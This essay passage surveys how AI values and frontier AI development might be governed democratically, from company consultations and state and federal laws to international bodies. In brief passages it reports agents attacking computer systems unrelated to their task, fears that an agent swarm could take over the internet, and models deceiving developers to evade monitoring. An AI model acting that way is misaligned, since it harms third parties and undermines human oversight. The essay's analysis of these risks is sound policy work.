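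The researchers tested for social bias by asking questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, and checking whether the model fell back on a stereotype. The model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights, drawn from this research, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company could have written such a principle without asking anyone, but it had not, which is a good argument for consulting people outside the company.

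The model with the public's constitution was, surprisingly, two to three percentage points less representative of the opinions of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that followed their wishes would resemble them less. The public's model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

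None of these tests directly measures whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. OpenAI has since published a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, and reports that its newer models comply better. Without such tests, members of the public who helped write a rule would have to take the company's word that it had any effect.

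*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the experiment a step towards more democratic AI but criticizes it as a form of majority rule. The requirement for support in both opinion groups partly answers this objection, because it prevented the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it did not protect minorities scattered across both groups.

### What OpenAI did with the answers

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design ways of consulting the public. It announced a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI in May 2023, chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and that some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information,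 that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. But each of its sessions included a few people who thought an AI's answers on certain questions should never be restricted, and the majority outvoted them.

OpenAI then promised to build a system for incorporating public input into its models and set up a team to do it. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, complains that it never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Some smaller steps followed, and in February 2025 OpenAI reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to the Model Spec.

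OpenAI ran the fullest test in August 2025. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, all of whom could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

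This is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it first seems. The company chose the prompts, and AI models wrote the answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had been trained on data about human preferences, which could have brought its reading of the rules closer to what people like. The result would then partly reflect the model's training rather than the rules.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with them. OpenAI gives three main outcomes:

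| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the party, politician or campaign | Adopted | It clarified an existing principle |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and product work on safeguards |

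OpenAI adopted the change that clarified an existing policy and refused the one that would have altered the policy itself. Its later rules on campaigning are still restrictive, and they ban individualised campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they are sent. The company soon moved towards what participants wanted on erotica. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon produce it for verified adults (Fortune, 2025). But the survey may have had little to do with this, because rival companies already offered sexually explicit chatbots and demand for them was clear.

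OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. Participants ranked the answers to each prompt separately, without having to consider wider effects on society. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a single tailored message may still object to a machine that sends a different one to every voter. However, OpenAI designed the survey that way, and it could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. It also did not check its final proposals with them, which it lists among the study's limitations.

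In January 2026 OpenAI released more of its participants' input in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, some of which participants had written themselves. People rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). The criteria show why people disagree as well as how much. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context.

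The researchers scored a model's answer by adding up the criteria it met. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average has a weight of 12, while one that a single person wrote and rated 6 has a weight of 6. Counting the view of 16 people only twice as much as the view of one is a choice about political equality as much as statistics.

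A second version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. It is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. They tested both versions on 982 people, including 297 who were new to the study. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about three quarters of comparisons.

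By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally met about two of the four criteria for each prompt. That is less favorable than the 80% agreement in August, but the August figure measured how well people's rankings matched a machine's reading of the rules, while the later one measured how well the models' answers matched what people said they wanted. Hitzig and colleagues do not treat a low score as a fault in the model, and they stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

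### Meta's Community Forums

Anthropic and OpenAI collected individual opinions, while Meta had people talk to each other. Meta has run these discussions, called Community Forums, since 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which the political scientist James Fishkin directs.

| Date | Participants | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 6,488 | 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality |
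| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | How AI chatbots should give advice and deal with people |
| October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How AI agents should interact with users and personalise their help |
| November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How people should use AI agents, and with what safeguards |
| November 2025 | 319 | United States | AI glasses and other wearable devices |

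The forums use Fishkin's method, Deliberative Polling. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups and question a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the survey again. At the forum on wearables, software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened when anyone was rude. A control group took both surveys but did not attend.

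Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that discussion raised opposition to glasses that decide for themselves what to record from 55% to 73%, and lowered support for having no rules on using the glasses in public from 36% to 24%. Only 24% of participants wanted companies to decide how people may use the glasses in public, compared with 39% for governments and 68% for users themselves. Participants were judging a gadget, not the values of a powerful model, but the result still casts some doubt on the idea that a company's consultation gives it a public mandate.

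The forums also seem to improve people's opinion of AI. Stanford measured this in ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, and in every one, more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after the forum than before it. In the latest American sample, the share rose from 38% to 47%. Critics might suspect Meta of promoting its own products, although an outside committee vetted the briefing materials, and people may simply find more uses for AI as they learn about it. A control group can show that the event changed people's minds, but not whether the cause was better information or a favourable selection of it.

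For the 2025 forum on agents, Meta joined with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants were happy to use agents for low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, which they were more willing to accept if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI and preferred agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing from a person's location or language. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but doesn't name any product or policy that changed because of them. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, welcomed the results for confirming the importance of priorities the company already had.

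Meta has never promised to do more than listen to the public. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Meta, 2024) describes the 2023 forum as a complement to the advice the company gets from experts and other interested parties. Stanford plans another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

### The company keeps the last word

The main objection to all these exercises is that the company picks the questions and may ignore the answers. The exercises reach L1 at most on the Democracy Levels.

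The first half of the objection applies to some exercises more than others. Anthropic's participants could write their own statements, although researchers decided which to remove. OpenAI's participants could write their own criteria, but only for prompts the company had selected. Meta's participants discussed proposals that the organisers had drafted.

Companies have mostly acted on public input when it clarified a policy, agreed with existing plans or required little sacrifice. The disability principle is probably the best example of people outside a company adding something new. No survey or forum has made one of these companies give up something it badly wanted. OpenAI may well have been wise to refuse tailored political content, but it made that decision alone.

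The way Anthropic wrote its latest constitution, published in January 2026, also supports the critics. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with input from the model itself and a handful of outside experts, but none from the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude. Anthropic had helped to show in 2023 that a public process could work, so it cannot easily claim that nobody knew how to run one. Its 2025 interviews with Claude users do not fill the gap. According to Landemore, they covered, among other things, how people use AI and what they hope to use it for. Answers to those questions do not show how users think Claude should behave, such as when it should refuse an order.

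The new constitution would have been harder to write by public vote, though. The earlier one was a list of short principles, which people could vote on one by one. The new one is a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, which no one could assemble from the most popular sentences. Anthropic could still have asked the public to judge hard cases before writing it, or to review a draft.

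OpenAI's defence of how it writes its Model Spec applies to other companies too. Any employee may propose a change, dozens have written parts of the document, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI says many changes came from public feedback, which it gathers from forms, published criticism and surveys. It argues that nobody can keep a model's whole behaviour, its training and all the consequences in mind, so many specialists have to review each change. Some dangers, such as mass manipulation, also don't show up when people rank answers to individual prompts. OpenAI is therefore less willing to let public input alter its highest-ranking rules, such as those against helping to cause a catastrophe.

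This argument is a good reason to let specialists block dangerous proposals, but not much of a reason to let them ignore harmless ones. A company could publish its grounds for refusal in advance and adopt any public proposal unless one of those grounds applied, which would amount to L2. It could also let an independent body write the questions, and consult the participants again about any refusal. Facebook made a promise of this kind when it agreed to honour its users' votes if enough of them took part.

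Companies can also consult the public after drafting the rules. The Swiss researchers behind Apertus, a language model built by public institutions, wrote an 11-article charter for controversial subjects, drawing on Swiss traditions such as direct democracy and privacy. They then asked Swiss residents in a survey whether they agreed with it (*Apertus*, 2025). This approach would suit a long document like Anthropic's constitution better than a vote on separate statements. But people who can only approve or reject a text have little chance to add what it left out, and such additions were the Americans' most useful contribution in 2023.

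Even a binding process of this kind would cover only one of the five decisions about superintelligence, which values models should follow. In Anthropic's experiment, OpenAI's survey and Meta's forums, the companies asked people how a product should behave, but not whether to build a more powerful one or how fast. Huang and colleagues warned that their method could distract people from the need for public input into how AI companies are run.

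## Elected governments should decide by law

A legislature can take up the decisions that AI companies leave out of their surveys and forums. It can forbid a kind of model or set conditions for building one, and companies must comply. A citizens' assembly can't impose such rules unless a government gives it that authority. Every adult citizen has an equal vote for the people who write the law. Courts check that officials follow the law, and voters can remove a government that handles AI badly.

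Supporters of this design use "democratic" to mean rule by elected governments. Its main weakness as a way of consulting people is that each voter has one vote to cover taxes, wars, schools and everything else, so an election rarely shows clearly what they want done about AI. Between elections, unelected regulators make many of the detailed decisions.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

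The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich would improve those regulators instead of adding new forums beside them. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, and raises five objections:

- The demand has weak grounds, because it does not respond to any real need to make AI legitimate.
- Participation duplicates what existing institutions already do.
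- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, so it overlooks some problems and creates others.
- It is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompted the demand.

Himmelreich wants to raise the democratic quality of administration, meaning the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions. American law already has one tool for this, the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires an agency making a binding rule to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone, and explain its decision. People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court.

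OpenAI's 2025 survey gives some support to the objection about short-sightedness, because people who approved a single tailored political message did not have to consider millions of them. The cost objection applies less to a citizens' assembly than to a plan that consults everyone, because an assembly needs time from only a few hundred people, whom organisers can pay.

The first two objections depend heavily on the kind of AI being governed. Himmelreich published the paper in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A company doesn't need a public mandate to sell a spam filter, and discrimination law already covers much of what a hiring program might do. But nobody could opt out of living with superintelligence, and the United States still has no general federal law on frontier AI that public participation would duplicate.

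In Tech Policy Press, supporters of participation complain that people dismiss it as too slow, complex or costly. They reply that such a large change to public services, workplaces and social life needs a legitimate mandate. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight plausible-sounding sceptical arguments are misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks and warn only against dismissing it too early. Even if they are right, this does not show that more participation leads to better decisions.

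The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Himmelreich's remedy does not rule out agencies convening citizens' assemblies. It requires agencies that are open and answerable to the public, so one can judge laws and proposals for regulating frontier AI by whether they would create such agencies.

### What three states require

American states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe their main requirements.

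| Law | Main duties of the largest AI companies |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

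Under all three, the public mainly receives information. California also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking the law. None of the three gives citizens a say in how much risk is acceptable.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Successful lobbying by companies could explain this pattern, but so could legislators' caution about regulating a young technology. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the three laws that passed.

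### Two company proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for Congress. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models companies volunteer. Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later. Amodei (2026) explains the thinking behind Anthropic's plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Under these rules, the government would block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards.

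| Provision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies with the most capable models; the threshold is left open | Companies that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; recursive self-improvement | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes these worse |
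| Testing | CAISI evaluates the most capable models before public release, once it has the capacity | Companies test their own models and engage at least one independent evaluator |
| Power to stop a release | None: CAISI recommends changes and the company decides | Options include fines, a ban on releasing further models, and limits on models already in use |
| If the evaluation is not finished | The company may release the model without penalty | The company has committed a violation |
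| Publication | Safety frameworks and transparency reports, with a yearly outside audit | Safety frameworks, a document on each major new model, and a risk report at least every six months, which the evaluator reviews publicly |
| Incidents | Companies report them; no deadline | Companies report them within 15 days |
| Liability | No "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms | Following the federal rules gives no immunity under state law |
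| State laws | A complete federal framework replaces state laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces state law only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals, and only for the specific functions it takes over |

Anthropic's plan is stricter on most of these points, but weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified it. Under Anthropic's options, the agency would act after finding a violation, so its bans would apply to the offending company's next models. In extreme cases, it could also restrict a model already in use. Amodei's essay treats the power to block a release as essential, while the framework offers a range of approaches and lets policymakers start with a lighter one.

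One safeguard the framework suggests would narrow the power further by stopping the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could seek a remedy only if the company had skipped a required step, the outside evaluation was inadequate, or the company or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The evaluator would then have more influence over a release than any elected official. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

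Both plans also concentrate on the release or use of a model, which is late for superintelligence because a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor. OpenAI's mandatory evaluation would not apply until the company wanted to sell either model. OpenAI's plan would have outside assessors periodically examine internal use, and Anthropic's would make companies report on substantially riskier internal models. Neither plan requires a company to get permission before it starts training a more powerful model.

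### What each clause would need in order to work

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through OpenAI's plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan asks what Congress would have to build before each clause had any effect.

CAISI would need enough staff to evaluate every frontier release on time. If companies submitted six models and it could test only four in the time allowed, two would be released untested. A House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan thinks the cost of running tests is a smaller obstacle than matching industry salaries and setting up classified computing. She suggests that CAISI could get a limited extension when it misses a deadline, instead of the release being permitted automatically. Even if CAISI finished on time, the company could ignore the findings as long as it published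 them and its response. Bad publicity and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough for ordinary harms, but they can't undo a catastrophe.

The evaluators would also need a way to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control. There is no agreed method, and OpenAI would have CAISI develop one with the companies it tests. Khan regards this as the most lasting source of industry influence in the plan, because the choice of benchmark determines what counts as dangerous. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and make the final decisions about their content. Anthropic's independent evaluators would also lack an agreed method.

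Khan's other requirements are easier to meet:

- **Audits.** Someone other than the company should choose the auditor, or companies should have to rotate auditors. Few people are qualified to do the work. Since there are only about five frontier companies, the government could do it directly.
- **Transparency reports.** Congress could adopt existing templates quickly. It would still have to specify what a report contains, make companies file an uncensored copy with a regulator, and appoint someone to settle disputes over what they may hide.
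- **Incident reports.** The law must define an incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable one. Companies also cannot observe what happens to a model that people download and run themselves.
- **Whistleblowers.** Existing statutes offer good models, but a court would need to know what "severe risk" means before it could protect an employee for reporting one.
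- **Liability.** Congress must set a standard of care, decide who can sue, and settle whether following the rules is a full defence or only evidence of care.

Anthropic's framework meets some of these needs. For example, its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The framework would also let evaluators see unredacted reports and comment publicly on what the company left out.

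SB 53, a state law, already applies, while CAISI's new methods could take years. If Congress overrode state laws before those methods were ready, companies would face neither set of rules for a while. OpenAI says a comprehensive federal framework should be in place before state laws give way, but a law can be in place long before the agency can enforce it. Anthropic's condition is stronger because it ties the loss of state powers to the strength of the federal regime.

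Khan also noticed that OpenAI wants institutions that update their standards over time but leaves out the notice, public comment and reasons that normally accompany changes to binding rules. Himmelreich's argument depends on these democratic features of administration. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review at least once a year which companies the law covers, with input from civil society and others. It would also let companies quickly challenge the agency in court for doing too much, but gives citizens no equivalent way to challenge it for doing too little. People could still bring claims under state law, which Anthropic would largely preserve.

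### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that risk prevention could not keep up unless companies slowed down as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. The plan has three steps:

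1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, work inside each company and check its training as well as its finished models. Besides making this pledge itself, Anthropic asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
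3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the second step, "democratic" describes the countries where the companies are based. Citizens do not take part in the coordination, and the government's job is mainly to remove legal obstacles to it. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. But the plan includes no body to hold that deliberation and no promise from companies to obey the result.

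The legal obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In its June plan, OpenAI made a similar request for legal certainty for companies that share safety information. Khan points out that existing exemptions of this kind mostly cover narrow facts about cyberattacks. Rivals who discussed when to release their products could also use those talks to reduce competition. Congress could avoid this problem by setting the limits itself, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

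In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would have a good reason to apply for one. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron.

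This is a strong criticism of the September pledge, which Anthropic can withdraw. It is less fair to Anthropic's June framework, which includes penalties, proof that evaluators are independent, and possibly a waiting period before evaluators could take jobs in the industry. Karpf's broader complaint, that Amodei wants only rules that would favour Anthropic, is harder to judge. A law requiring every company to do what Anthropic already does would help Anthropic, but it could also make the public safer.

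The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the plan begins too late. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that a legitimate process would start by deciding whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone. In February Amodei said that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, but that it would take years. Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027.

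Amodei restated his position on 25 November 2026, in reply to an Axios report that some people at Anthropic want humanity to hand certain decisions to AI. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said his essays had constantly stressed "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes." Lovely then asked him whether any public would vote to allow recursive self-improvement.

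Amodei's answer is consistent with his support for regulating releases, but it does not address Lovely's objection about the decision to build. But Lovely is too confident that voters would refuse. Many Americans who tell pollsters that AI should slow down may still want it eventually.

### The federal position in December 2026

Members of Congress have proposed many AI bills. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained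 that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act followed in the House. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft, too, would override state laws. By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*).

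OpenAI also changed its position, with Lehane (2026) calling in *The AI policy window is open* for mandatory national rules and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. The company endorsed four more California bills, including some it had not supported before, and urged states to keep legislating until Congress acts.

As of early December, Congress had not enacted any of these federal proposals. Bills it does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. President Trump could also veto any bill that Congress passes. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

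The executive branch has not waited for a law. Trump's June executive order relied on companies to submit models for checks voluntarily. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had spent two months restricting some frontier models and selectively releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

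An elected president was ultimately responsible for those decisions, and they came much faster than a statute could have. But without published criteria, voters could not tell whether the government was protecting them or favouring certain companies, and a court would have had little to check the decisions against. Congress could keep that speed by letting an agency immediately suspend a model on grounds set out in law, and requiring a court to confirm the order within a fixed time. Anthropic's framework includes a version of this for imminent catastrophic risks.

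## International bodies should decide, with public consent as a condition

Congress answers only to American voters, who make up about 4% of humanity. If an American company built a superintelligence and lost control of it, everyone else would be in as much danger as Americans, without having had a vote. Even if the company kept control, the United States might be able to dominate every other country.

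This complaint draws on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people whose lives a decision will change should have a say in it. Taken literally, the principle would give foreigners a vote on American interest rates, which hardly anyone wants. The case for applying it to superintelligence depends on how large the effects would be and whether anyone could reverse them. Even if the principle applies, American voters would need other people's consent only to allow superintelligence in their own country, not to forbid it.

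Some heads of AI companies now say much the same. In September 2026 Altman told the UN Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). At the same meeting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned that no member of the council could contain the threat alone. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that inspects chemical weapons sites, point out that countries have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases (Robinson and Üzümcü, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). Three existing or former organisations serve as models for governing AI.

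### An inspection agency like the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. A country that has renounced nuclear weapons declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the declaration using seals, cameras and samples. If the declared figures do not match what the inspectors find, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

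OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed something similar for AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deploy them. It could find these projects partly by tracking computing power and energy use. Companies would start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it compulsory. The authority would deal with threats to human survival and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

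OpenAI also suggested that the leading projects could agree, with the authority's backing, to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. This is the sort of arrangement needed in the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe, since inspectors could show each project whether the others were keeping to the limit.

The statement says that the most powerful systems must have "strong public oversight", and that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds within which AI operates. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The Democratic Inputs programme, which it announced the same month, covered how models should behave but not the authority's own decisions, such as where to set the threshold. Under this design, developers could begin without a public vote, and development would go ahead unless inspectors objected.

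OpenAI argued against stopping the development of superintelligence altogether because that would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. But an authority that could find every project above a threshold would need much of the same surveillance. A ban and such an authority would differ mainly in what happens after inspectors find a project.

The nuclear precedent also has a large gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China to accept the inspections it requires of everyone else, because they already had nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this exemption would miss most of what it needed to inspect. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026,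 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Both countries can also veto Security Council action, so reporting them to the council would put little pressure on them.

### A joint laboratory like CERN

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could easily afford its machines alone. Member states pay in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

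In its statement, OpenAI mentions a version of this for AI, in which major governments would set up a project that many existing efforts would join. The attraction is that members would no longer race each other, so researchers could spend another year on safety tests without losing a market to a competitor. A council of governments would make the decisions that company boards make now.

Some of the features that make CERN easy to trust would be hard to keep in a superintelligence project. Publishing the design would let anyone with enough chips build a superintelligence, but outsiders would have little reason to believe a secret laboratory's assurances. A ban on military work would mean less, because a model that can design medicines can probably also design weapons. The project would also have to absorb private companies that expect to make fortunes from AI, a problem CERN did not face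 with particle physics. A single world project would be close to the singleton that Dickens fears, because if one government gained control of it, no rival project could resist.

### A shared venture like Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people will probably use advanced AI mainly for commercial purposes, so a commercial organisation should be considered as a model alongside CERN. The paper's model is Intelsat, the body that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant intellectual work and is therefore less capable than superintelligence.

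In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite communications system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements to own it jointly. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed for contracts to develop it. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

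Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States just over 60% of the votes. A cap on new members' votes kept the US share at 50.5% or more, so nothing could pass without the United States. But for 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European member. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, and the Europeans could no longer block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

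The interim agreements committed the United States to negotiating permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreements capped the American share at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition. Every state had an equal vote in an Assembly of Parties, while a smaller board, whose membership depended on shares, handled daily management.

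Forethought thinks an AGI project could plausibly borrow this structure, with weighted votes and larger majorities for important decisions. A small group of allies could sign an interim agreement first, and other countries could join later with more limited access to the technology. Forethought leaves open who should belong, how to weight the votes, how large the majorities should be, and whether the world should have an international AGI project at all. It expects US allies to have a stronger bargaining position than in 1964, because the United States depends on Taiwan for chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them.

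Intelsat was quick to set up partly because it left so many countries out. The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the first negotiations, in part because it expected them to demand one vote per state. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971. Tanner and colleagues report that China has already begun setting up a rival organisation for AI, and that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. A venture among American allies would spread control and profits more widely than a single company does, but it could not claim the consent of people in the countries it excluded.

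### How the voting rule changes the decision

Suppose five countries run a joint project, and their governments vote on whether to train a much more powerful model.

| Country | Share of investment | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 15% | 5% |
| C | 12% | 10% |
| D | 8% | 10% |
| E | 5% | 55% |

If a simple majority decides, the outcome depends on how the project counts votes as well as on who is in favour:

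| Countries in favour | Votes by investment | One state, one vote | Votes by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75%, passes | 2 of 5, fails | 25%, fails |
| B, C and D | 35%, fails | 3 of 5, passes | 25%, fails |
| D and E | 13%, fails | 2 of 5, fails | 65%, passes |

If votes are weighted by investment, A can train the model even if the other four all object. Intelsat's 1964 rule would prevent this by requiring A to win another 12.5% of the votes. A could get these from B alone, or from C together with D or E. After 60 days, C's support alone would be enough. The other four could never overrule A, because together they hold only 40% of the votes.

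In a body with all 193 UN members, allocating votes by computing power would give the United States about 75% of the votes and China 15%. Allocating them by population would give the two countries about 4% and 17%, and giving every country one vote would leave each with about half a percent. The United States is very unlikely to accept votes by population or one vote per country, and most other countries would have little reason to accept votes by computing power.

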